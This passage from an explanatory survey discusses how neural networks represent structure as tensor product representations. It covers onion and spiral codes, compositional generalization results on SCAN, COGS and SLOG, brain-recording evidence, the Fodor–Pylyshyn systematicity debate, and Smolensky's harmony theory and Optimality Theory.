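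The reply doesn't work for reading the code. Exact unbinding needs linearly independent role vectors, but any two one-number vectors are multiples of each other. An unbinding number u for the second position would have to satisfy u × 0.1 = 1 and u × 1 = 0, which is impossible. Multiplying the vector for A B B by 10 gives (10, 1.1), which still contains the A from the first position at ten times the strength of the correct letter. The real networks have a separate scale for each number in the hidden state, so their roles need not be exact multiples. Even so, neither linear probes nor a nonlinear probe that predicted all the symbols at once could decode the sequence from the networks with 64 numbers in the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues succeeded only with decoders that removed each symbol before reading the next.

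The formula therefore still holds, but there is no longer a guarantee that a single linear step can recover the filler of any role. That guarantee matters more than the formula to researchers who want to monitor a network with linear probes.

The nearly perfect fits to the GRUs that reversed lists of letters, and the successful surgery on those GRUs, are also compatible with an onion code. Their hidden states had 64 numbers, but 26 letters in six positions make 156 letter-position pairs, so they may have faced the same pressure to save space as the small networks of Csordás and colleagues.

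In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) found that changes in size alone did not fully capture how an LSTM trained on real words encoded position. The network repeats the 30,000 most frequent English words, one phoneme (speech sound) at a time. Each phoneme's contribution to the hidden state shrank at later positions, but it also changed direction, until the contributions of the same phoneme at distant positions were nearly orthogonal. They call this pattern a spiral, whereas in an onion only the size changes. When they edited one phoneme to turn a real word into a made-up one, the decoder produced the intended result 72% of the time with a spiral and 63% with an onion. Copying a separate set of directions for each position or pair of positions worked at most 17% of the time.

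Momeni and colleagues describe both codes as compressed TPRs that differ only in their role vectors. In a spiral, the role vectors turn as well as shrink, so they are no longer multiples of each other. In a full TPR, this would make unbinding possible again, but not robust. For example, if r<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and r<sub>2</sub> = (0.06, 0.08), the unbinding vector for the second position is (0, 12.5), which could make an error in the hidden state 12.5 times as large.

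One result suggests that the sum of pairs is an incomplete explanation. Edits worked 72% of the time on all made-up words, but 87% of the time on those whose three-phoneme sequences all occur in the training words. Either the hidden state contains some information about combinations of phonemes, or the decoder is less likely to produce unfamiliar combinations when its input is slightly wrong.

Nobody has shown that large language models use onions or spirals. Csordás and colleagues suspect they might, because these models have to fit very many features into comparatively small vectors. But an onion has to be read in order, forwards or backwards, and a language model often needs a word from the middle of a text. A transformer can also store words separately at different tokens, which a recurrent network can't do.

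### Chosen roles and simple sentences

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers chose in advance which roles to look for. McCoy and colleagues did so deliberately, because it is easier to study how networks represent structure when there is little doubt about which structure an input has. Zhang and McCoy kept to fixed patterns for the same reason.

The evidence comes from inputs that suit the hypothesis. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple symbolic program could perfectly solve every task they gave the networks. Ordinary language is less regular. Soulos and colleagues give the example of "in-", which turns "offensive" into its opposite but leaves the meaning of "flammable" unchanged. A sum of fitted pairs might describe how a model handles "inoffensive" but not how it handles "inflammable".

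Tensor product representations fit language models less closely than embedding models, even on the simplest sentences. Zhang and McCoy suggest this is because nothing in a language model's training requires the vector at a period to represent the sentence.

The sentences in the experiment differed in only three words, so all the variation in the vectors must have depended on those words. With vectors as large as the ones used, the formula can give each word in each role any contribution. Unless the fitting stopped short of the best solution, the 26% to 36% of the variance that the formula missed in language models' period vectors must therefore depend on combinations of words, such as what an actor is likely to see. That percentage directly measures how much a sum of separate word-role pairs leaves out of those vectors.

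Computing time has also limited the range of models tested. Replacing the vectors for whole problems in GPT-OSS took McCoy and colleagues more than 3,000 hours on graphics processors, so they did it for only one language model.

Letting a program find the roles would remove the most obvious source of bias. ROLE did this for the GRU that learned SCAN, and its roles fitted far better than any scheme designed by hand, but they were not fully discrete. When Soulos and colleagues replaced each word's blend of roles with its strongest one and changed nothing else, substitution accuracy fell from 95% to 82%. Accuracy mostly recovered once they fitted new vectors to the discrete roles, so discrete roles do describe the network well, although the solution ROLE found still relied partly on blends.

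That GRU had a hidden state of 100 numbers and a vocabulary of a few command words. ROLE also only had to find the roles, because its fillers were the input words. In a large language model, a program might have to find the fillers as well, such as the subject of a conversation or the intention behind a request. McCoy and colleagues suggest checking whether the variable-like subspaces that Xinting Huang and Michael Hahn find by unsupervised learning correspond to roles.

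### Compositional codes without compositional behaviour

If networks build "hedgehog as object" from a vector for "hedgehog" and a vector for "object", they should correctly process a sentence with "hedgehog" as its object even if the word appeared only as a subject in training. Networks have often failed tests of this kind. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced SCAN and showed that recurrent networks did badly when the test commands differed systematically from those in training. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published COGS, which tests how well networks translate sentences into logical formulas. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object.

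Pretrained language models still have trouble with some of these tests after fine-tuning on the training examples. Fu and Liu (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*. In the table, "imitation" means ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and "reward" means that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each completely correct answer.

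| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, reward | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 12% | 18% | 18% | 23% |
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69% | 72% | 78% | 79% |
| COGS | 81% | 84% | 82% | 83% |
| GeoQuery, new template | 50% | 52% | 74% | 75% |
| CFQ (questions into database queries) | 81% | 83% | 79% | 81% |

On longer SCAN sequences, these models did only slightly better than the small transformer in the tree-machine experiments, whose best score was 7%. The COGS scores are harder to interpret because pretraining data contains many sentences with "hedgehog" as a grammatical object, so the combination isn't really new to a pretrained model.

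Models have also had difficulty with structures nested more deeply than those in training. Wei (2026) reports earlier results for LLaMA on SLOG, an extension of COGS, in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*. The model was 99% accurate on chains of three prepositional phrases but 21% on chains of five to twelve. It got none right when clauses were nested in the middle of other clauses to a depth of five or more.

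Specialized systems do much better. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes one that solves 99.6% of SCAN after training on random artificial grammars, although it needs a specification of SCAN's grammar. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?* (2025) notes that nearly perfect methods rely on extra training examples or on drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

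These results don't show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do, since the models in the table are from 2024, have seven or eight billion weights and were fine-tuned on narrow tasks. But the results do show that a network can have a largely compositional code and still fail, which its designers wouldn't expect at first.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop compositional codes only for combinations that appear in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, the method behind the well-known analogy between "king", "queen", "man" and "woman". Word2vec starts with a table of arbitrary vectors, one for each word, and training has to move each vector into place. If "queen" never appeared in the training text, its vector would stay where it started, and the table's compositional structure wouldn't extend to it.

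This would explain why networks fail some tests more than others. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Robert Hadley's distinction between weak and strong systematicity. A network is weakly systematic if it can handle new sentences in which every word has a familiar position, and strongly systematic if it can also handle words in new positions. The survey suggests that the ordinary SCAN test may require only weak systematicity, while COGS requires strong. A code that covers only familiar pairs would then be enough for SCAN but not for COGS. The GRU that Soulos and colleagues studied scored 98% on the ordinary SCAN test.

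But the comparison with word2vec is limited, because a recurrent network or transformer has no table of pairs. It computes the vector for "hedgehog as object" with the same weights it uses for every other object, so some of the structure should carry over without further training. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) found that even a network with random weights preserves compositional structure if its inputs have it. The paper traces success and failure at generalizing partly to the statistics of the training set. On this view, the vector for a new combination may be in the right place even though the later part of the network has learned the wrong thing from its training examples.

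Fu and Liu's experiments at least partly support this second explanation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' mistakes often reproduced structures that were common in training. Reinforcement learning made the first answer more accurate, but when allowed many attempts, models trained either way succeeded about equally often. So the fine-tuned models could already produce many of the right answers, but ranked familiar wrong ones above them. If they had lacked a usable code for the new combinations, more attempts should have helped much less.

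Work on images shows how much a suitable code could help a network handle new combinations of features. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that being able to decode each feature, such as shape or colour, from the network's vectors with a classifier isn't enough. But if the vectors are sums of separate contributions from the features, two combinations for each value of a feature are enough in theory to classify all the others perfectly. The vectors for the new combinations must have this form too, which the explanation by McCoy and colleagues calls into question.

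Wei's own system gives a different kind of evidence because its successes and failures are unusually clear. It adds only 81,000 trainable weights to a frozen BERT and works out the type of each phrase through repeated local updates. It scored 67% overall and handled nesting perfectly at every tested depth. In the training data, phrases that modify a noun appear only to the right of the verb, and the system failed on every sentence in which a prepositional phrase modified the subject, to the left of the verb. Its success on new sentences depended on whether training had covered the operation. McCoy and colleagues propose something similar, but for individual pairs rather than kinds of combination. The system uses discrete codes and grammatical types derived from the correct answers, so an ordinary transformer may behave differently.

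The two explanations could both be true of the same network. The withheld-pair tests don't distinguish between them, because the networks themselves were trained on every pair.

### Evidence from brains

Smolensky hoped that tensor products would help explain the mind as well as artificial networks. Few studies have looked for anything similar in brain recordings, and none has established that brains bind by multiplication.

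Momeni and colleagues made the most direct attempt, looking for the pattern from their word-repeating network in the brain activity of 20 people with epilepsy. The patients had electrodes implanted for medical reasons and listened to 152 short sentences. The researchers analyzed recordings from 59 electrodes in nine of the patients, all in a region of the temporal lobe that responds to speech. For each phoneme after the first in a word, they calculated how much the pattern of activity changed from the previous phoneme.

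These changes became smaller as the word went on, with a correlation of −0.38 between position and size. Later phonemes are usually easier to predict, and predictable sounds cause weaker responses, so the researchers also compared phonemes of similar predictability. The decline remained, apart from a rise at the fourth position among the least predictable phonemes. The direction of the change also differed between consonants and vowels. An onion or a spiral would produce both findings. The recordings had too few repetitions of the same phonemes to test for the rotation that distinguishes a spiral.

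A shrinking response is weak evidence of multiplication, because the response could also shrink if the brain added a phoneme's pattern to a separate position pattern that faded during the word. Multiplication also predicts that the differences between phonemes shrink, which the total size of the response doesn't measure. As Momeni and colleagues point out, the recordings show that information about position is available in this region, but not that any other part of the brain uses it.

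*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* comes closer to the binding problem by studying animals choosing between two offers. It starts from a code that adds up a pattern for each offer's value and one for its position. Like a single vector that adds a tag to each word, this code loses track of which value belongs to which position. The brain could avoid this by representing value along different directions for each position. The study describes these sets of directions as partly overlapping. It argues that more overlap helps the animal apply what it has learned about value at one position to the other, while less overlap makes it easier to tell which value belongs where. Overlapping role vectors in a TPR involve the same compromise between generalization and leakage. But the brain could use different directions for the two positions without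 forming a product of a value vector and a position vector, just as a language model could use different directions for filler-role pairs without forming a product of filler and role vectors.

Two studies of human brain activity are relevant to parts of the account. In *Decoding words during sentence production*, researchers trained classifiers on brain activity while people named pictures. The same classifiers could identify the nouns as people said them in lists and in active sentences, so part of a word's pattern stays the same when the word is used in a sentence. A filler vector should have this property, but most theories of language would predict the same result. *Mapping the dynamics of visual feature coding* compared sets of images that had the same basic features in different combinations. Most combinations could be decoded from brain activity, typically later than the individual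 features. A plain sum of feature patterns can't explain this, but the result concerns features such as colour and form, which have no roles like subject and object.

McCoy and colleagues also argue indirectly that brains may have TPRs, since they found them in several very different kinds of artificial network. TPRs also fit the vectors of language models, which predict brain responses to language fairly well, so TPRs might predict those responses too. But McCoy and colleagues stress that the studies of TPRs and the studies of brain responses used different stimuli, and that only brain recordings could settle whether brains have TPRs.

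That chain has another gap, because TPRs capture only part of a language model's vectors and language models predict only part of brain activity. The part of the vectors that resembles brain activity could be mostly the part that TPRs miss. If brain responses mainly reflected a sentence's topic or how predictable its next word was, a language model could match them well with almost no contribution from its filler-role pairs.

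## Does a network with this structure contain symbols?

In their 1988 paper, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionist networks either couldn't explain human thought or explained it only by implementing a symbol system. Smolensky developed TPRs partly to give connectionists a third option. The dispute has become less hypothetical now that some networks seem to have learned TPRs without being designed to contain them.

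### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument has five steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This holds so regularly that it can't be a coincidence.
3. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
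4. The representations in connectionist networks have no such parts, so these networks leave systematicity unexplained.
5. A network could be wired to run a symbol system. But then the symbols would explain systematicity, and the network would explain only how the hardware works.

*Systematicity redux* restates the last two steps as a dilemma for any connectionist theory of the mind.

To support the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals don't have them either. It would be strange if an animal could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose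 the one in which the triangle is larger.

For the fourth step, they described two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever one has the form "P and Q", it writes P. The connectionist machine has a unit labelled "A and B" that excites a unit labelled A. Unlike its label, the first unit has no parts, and the machine would work the same way with any other labels. A designer could just as easily build a network that infers A from "A and B and C" but not from "A and B", which is not how people reason.

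They made the same complaint about networks with a separate item for each combination, such as John-as-agent. If these items have no internal structure, John-as-agent has no more in common with John-as-patient than with "has a handle", so nothing explains why a mind with one should have the other. The experiments that withheld filler-role pairs test for this kind of code, and most of the networks did better than such a code would allow. The fourth step therefore appears to be false for those networks.

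Some critics rejected that step from the start. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that many connectionists were already trying to build structured representations, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered networks with structured representations but dismissed the idea as "Utopian" because they knew of no serious proposal for such a network.

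### Smolensky's replies

In his first reply, published in 1987, Smolensky argued without using tensor products that a vector could have parts that vary with context and merely resemble one another. He imagined taking the features that represent a cup with coffee and removing those that represent an empty cup. The remaining features represent coffee as found in a cup. Doing the same for a can, a tree or a man with coffee would leave different features.

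Fodor and Pylyshyn thought resemblance was too weak to guarantee valid inferences. "Turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" together imply that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but the conclusion wouldn't be guaranteed if "slower than" meant something slightly different in each sentence.

TPRs avoid this problem because a filler has the same vector in every role. In his replies up to 1991, Smolensky argued that a TPR therefore has real constituents but is still not a classical string of symbols. Its constituents overlap on the same units, and the network processes them by arithmetic on activations. For example, one matrix can extract the left subtree of a tree's right subtree without first producing the right subtree. *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012) claims more generally that such a network computes symbolic functions, but that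 no algorithm over symbols describes how it gets from input to output.

Whether this escapes the dilemma depends on what "implementing" means. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defends Smolensky with a strict definition. A system implements a higher-level description only if that description is a complete and precise step-by-step account of what the system does. Machine code implements a Fortran program in this sense, but a matrix that skips the intermediate tree doesn't implement the two-step Lisp program.

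A defender of symbols can reply that compilers also merge steps. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a classical machine could have a hard-wired program and carry out many operations at once. Skipping a step is therefore weak evidence of a different kind of architecture. Smolensky's stronger argument, and the one his critics attacked, is that the constituents overlap.

### Are the parts of a sum really there?

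In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) objected that a TPR's constituents aren't present in the network. The word "John" is on the page when someone writes "John loves the girl", but a network that represents a sum of vectors contains only the total. For example, the activations (3, 1) could be the sum of (1, 0) and (2, 1), or of (2, 2) and (1, −1), and none of these four vectors is anywhere in the network. They concluded that such constituents can't cause anything. This matters because Fodor and Pylyshyn had required the physical counterparts of symbols to cause a system's behaviour.

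The lack of a unique decomposition is the easier half of the objection to answer. In the earlier two-letter example, the matrix for AB had the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its fillers are A and B if the roles are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the fillers are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), which aren't letters. Both decompositions are mathematically correct, but a network whose weights contain the unbinding vectors for the first pair of roles responds to A and B. Guarini notes that how a string divides into symbols also depends on the system that reads it. A classical machine must be built to divide "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill".

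The philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two kinds of compositionality in 1990. In concatenative compositionality, an expression physically contains its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and recovering them. For example, the pair (3, 1) can be encoded as 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>1</sup> = 24. Neither 3 nor 1 appears in "24", but factorizing it recovers both numbers in the right order. TPRs with linearly independent roles are functionally compositional because unbinding recovers every filler exactly.

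Later philosophers often stated the dispute in these terms. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, contrasts concatenative classical representations with non-concatenative connectionist ones and argues that the systematic way honeybees navigate supports the classical side.

Van Gelder's distinction shows that a representation can have parts without containing them, but not that the parts can be causes. The 3 encoded in 72 has no effect unless some process responds to it. In a network, ordinary units can do this. If a unit has the weights w, its input from a TPR is

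w · s = w · (f<sub>1</sub> ⊗ r<sub>1</sub>) + w · (f<sub>2</sub> ⊗ r<sub>2</sub>) + …

Each binding adds its own term, and replacing one filler with another changes the input by the same amount whatever the other fillers are. Similarly, a radio antenna has only one voltage at any moment, the sum of the signals from many stations, but a tuned receiver responds to just one of them.

Fodor and McLaughlin's test also distinguishes between codes that can have the same effects. Registers pass because each filler has its own units, while distributed roles fail. If the next units only compute weighted sums of their inputs, suitable weights make them respond identically to both codes, so a part can have its own effect without having its own units. If the next units are nonlinear, the effect of one binding on their output can depend on all the others, so whether the parts have stable effects in a real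 network has to be tested by experiment.

### What constituent surgery adds

Constituent surgery tests whether the fitted pairs are causes. On a common philosophical account, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Surgery replaces one pair and leaves the rest alone, and GPT-OSS usually responded as intended. On this account, the pairs are causes even though no unit or group of units holds just one of them.

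A critic could still say that the network responds only to the vector as a whole. If a TPR fits well, the edited vector is close to the one the network would have computed for the edited sentence. Any network that handles that sentence correctly should then respond correctly to the edited vector, however it processes vectors. Even a decoder that looked up whole vectors in a table would pass the test.

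The decoders in the list networks can't be lookup tables. A small decoder couldn't store hundreds of millions of possible lists one by one, and these networks also handle lists that were not in their training data. Their decoders must use what different lists have in common. The surgery results therefore contradict the claim that the parts of a sum can't affect behaviour.

The evidence from the edits doesn't show everything Fodor and Pylyshyn required. A classical process applies to any representation of the right form, as the tape machine's rule applies to every "P and Q". The edits show that changing a part changes the result, but not that the network gets the result by applying general operations to the parts. The edits to GPT-OSS were also repeated at every layer, so they show little about how the parts at one layer produce those at the next. McCoy and colleagues leave for future work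 the question of how later parts of a network process TPRs.

### Must such a network be systematic?

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that TPRs make systematic thought possible but not necessary, whereas classical systems have systematicity built in. They said Smolensky could wire a network to represent "a loves b" if and only if it represents "b loves a", but could equally wire one to represent "a loves b" if and only if it represents *The Last of the Mohicans*.

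Guarini replies that they judged connectionism in general when they should have judged Smolensky's architecture. If a network has vectors for John, loving and the girl, vectors for the three roles, and a mechanism that binds any filler to any role, it can represent both sentences. Robert Hadley also rejects the argument from necessity and observes that if it were correct, probably no existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's.

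Classical systems don't guarantee systematicity either. A grammar could have one category for words that can be subjects and another for words that can be objects, with "John" only in the first and "the girl" only in the second. It would generate "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John", and a machine using it would still be classical. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works because they assume that both expressions are noun phrases and that noun phrases can go in either position. They cite evidence that children never treat subjects and objects as having different internal structures, but symbols alone don't explain this fact about children. The matching assumption for TPRs is that every filler can be bound to every role. Both theories explain systematicity by assuming that their parts can combine freely, without explaining why they must.

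Networks that learn TPRs are in a weaker position than the one Guarini defends, because they have no built-in general binding mechanism. Their architecture would also let them use an unrelated vector for every filler-role pair. If they do compose their pairs, the reason must be their training, and they often fail on combinations that training left out. TPRs explain how these networks can behave systematically, but explaining why they do also requires an account of their training data.

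### Three views of symbols

McCoy and colleagues describe three positions on how neural networks relate to symbols.

**Eliminativism** is the view that theories of thinking can do without symbols. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, its best-known defenders, wanted a single process to produce both regular and irregular behaviour. In their past-tense model, for example, the same connections produce "walked" and "came". They thought symbolic rules describe such a process roughly at best. McClelland and others wrote in 2010 that symbolic theories are "occasionally useful but often misleading".

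Rumelhart and McClelland also doubted that unlimited nesting was essential to human thought, because hardly anyone can understand "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved." Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people have no trouble with the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which each clause also contains another. The difficulty of Rumelhart and McClelland's sentence must therefore come from something other than nesting, such as how much the reader has to hold in memory.

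**Implementationalism** is the view that a network can behave like a symbol system only by implementing one. Gary Marcus held this view, as did Fodor and Pylyshyn, who compared networks to the VAX, a computer of the time. A VAX also consists of simple elements that switch at a threshold and pass signals to one another, but to understand how it processes information, you have to study its programs. If brains are similar, neural networks would matter to psychology about as much as molecules do to geology.

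**Limitivism**, Smolensky's view, is that networks come close to being symbol systems but reach that state only in an ideal limit. In 1988 he compared symbolic theories to Newtonian mechanics, which is accurate for large objects even though they consist of particles that don't obey its laws. McCoy and colleagues consider limitivism the view most likely to be correct. They suggest several possible limits, including unlimited training, unlimited network size, perfect numerical precision and the absence of noise, but don't say which one applies.

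These results are a problem for the strongest form of eliminativism, because a symbolic formula predicts in detail how to change a network's behaviour. A moderate eliminativist could answer that a simple symbolic program can solve the tasks tested, so one would expect symbolic theories to be useful there.

The evidence against implementationalism is weaker. McCoy and colleagues point out that the surgery on GPT-OSS succeeded only 90.3% of the time. But some of the failures may be due to slightly wrong fitted vectors or role schemes, and GPT-OSS also makes mistakes without surgery. Besides, small deviations don't count against implementation. A computer implements its program even though its voltages are never exactly right. Deviations would favour limitivism over implementationalism only if they affected behaviour in ways that no symbolic account captures.

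McCoy and colleagues see more direct support for a limit in the fact that the decoder did better with fitted period vectors than with GPT-OSS's own, as if it relied on an ideal structure that the real vectors only approximate. But as discussed earlier, that result has other possible explanations. A limit also implies a trend, and this experiment only measured a gap in models that had finished training. Csordás and colleagues' GRUs come closer to showing a trend. In the smallest, the researchers could not find a separate set of directions for each position, while in the largest such directions worked perfectly. But this evidence covers one small task and only one of the possible limits.

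### Symbols in the problem or in the mind

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), Griffiths, Lake and colleagues argue that symbols can be important to a theory of the mind even if the mind doesn't compute with them. They use David Marr's distinction between levels of explanation. A theory at the computational level describes the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, while a theory at the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps the system uses. For example, arithmetic is a good description of what a person adding up a bill is trying to do, whatever goes on in their head.

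Researchers used to infer symbols at the algorithmic level from three features of human behaviour: people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce an open-ended variety of sentences and learn from little data. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now do similar things. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67% of sentences had a syntactic structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Other networks learn new rules from a few examples after training on many small learning problems, a method called meta-learning. These networks sometimes match human answers better than purely symbolic models do, because people also use shortcuts and make unsystematic mistakes.

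The comparison is weakest for learning from little data. Large language models train on trillions of words, while a child hears perhaps 10 to 100 million, and networks trained on that amount are much less capable. The successful networks also learn from material that symbolic systems produced, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Griffiths and colleagues therefore keep symbols at the computational level, as a description of what networks and people learn to do. They ask for new evidence about the algorithmic level, including from inside the networks.

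The studies of TPRs provide some of this evidence, which partly restores Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that systematic behaviour implies structured representations. The networks that master structured tasks generally seem to have representations with reusable parts. If networks behaved systematically without structured representations, the argument would fail. Fodor and Pylyshyn may therefore have been right that systematic behaviour requires structure, but wrong that connectionist networks lack it. The evidence doesn't settle whether people rely on such structure, since they may solve the same problems differently.

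### Harmony

Smolensky's own theory goes beyond TPRs. It also includes an account of processing, in which a network settles into the state with the highest score on a measure called harmony. A state has high harmony if units joined by positive connections are active together and units joined by negative connections aren't. With K for the matrix of connection weights, which must be symmetric, the harmony of an activation vector s is

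H(s) = ½ s · Ks

If s is a TPR with the bindings b<sub>1</sub>, b<sub>2</sub>, …, this becomes

H(s) = ½ Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> b<sub>i</sub> · Kb<sub>j</sub>

The score is thus a sum of terms, one for each binding and one for each pair of bindings. Each term works like a symbolic rule with a strength, such as "a consonant at the end of a syllable lowers the score by 3 points". The score is both a property of the units' activity and a measure of how well a structure obeys a set of rules.

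This idea led to Optimality Theory, which Smolensky and the linguist Alan Prince introduced in 1993 and which became a leading theory of the sound patterns of languages. In this theory, all languages share the same constraints. The constraints conflict, so even correct words violate some of them, and languages differ in which ones take priority. Suppose one constraint forbids syllables that end in a consonant and another forbids dropping sounds. The table shows the harmony of two pronunciations of "tat", depending on the penalty for violating each constraint.

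| Pronunciation | Violation | Final consonant costs 3, dropped sound costs 1 | Final consonant costs 1, dropped sound costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tat | final consonant | −3 | −1 |
| ta | dropped sound | −1 | −3 |

With the first set of penalties, the best pronunciation is "ta", and with the second it is "tat". Optimality Theory itself uses a strict ranking, in which one violation of a higher constraint is worse than any number of violations of lower ones. Penalties of 100, 10 and 1 have the same effect as long as no pronunciation violates a constraint more than nine times. Three constraints have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible rankings, so linguists can calculate which kinds of language the theory allows and compare them with real ones.

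Smolensky proves that the correct forms under such a grammar are the ones with the highest harmony. A network could therefore find them by spreading activation, without applying rules in sequence. Spreading activation alone may stop at a state that has higher harmony than its neighbours but not the highest overall, so he adds random noise to help the network escape such states.

### Partly active symbols

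A network that settles gradually passes through states that don't correspond to any symbolic structure. Halfway through, the first sound of a word might be 70% t and 30% k:

(0.7 f<sub>t</sub> + 0.3 f<sub>k</sub>) ⊗ r<sub>first</sub>

This is still a valid vector, but no string of letters matches it. Smolensky therefore adds another process that pushes the network towards vectors that represent definite structures. The symbols then accurately describe the result, but not how the network reaches it. A network that settles on the wrong vector produces an error, so one model can account for both the rules of a language and the mistakes people make when they use it.

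In other versions of the theory, partly active symbols are a permanent part of what a speaker knows. The French word "petit" normally ends in a silent t, but speakers pronounce the t before a vowel, as in "petit ami". Linguists have disagreed about whether this t belongs to the first word or the second. In 2016, Smolensky and Matthew Goldrick proposed that both words contain a partly active t. As a made-up example, if a t needed an activity of 1 to be pronounced, 0.6 from "petit" and 0.5 from "ami" would be enough together, though neither would be enough alone.

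So far, the experiments on trained networks support Smolensky's account of representation much more than his account of processing. DISCOVER normally treats each filler and role as either fully present or absent, although McCoy and colleagues suggest extending it to partly active ones. The experiments also don't measure harmony, and a standard transformer computes each token's vectors in a fixed number of layers instead of updating them until they settle. For the network that learned SCAN, discrete roles worked almost as well as ROLE's blends, so that network may not need partly active symbols.
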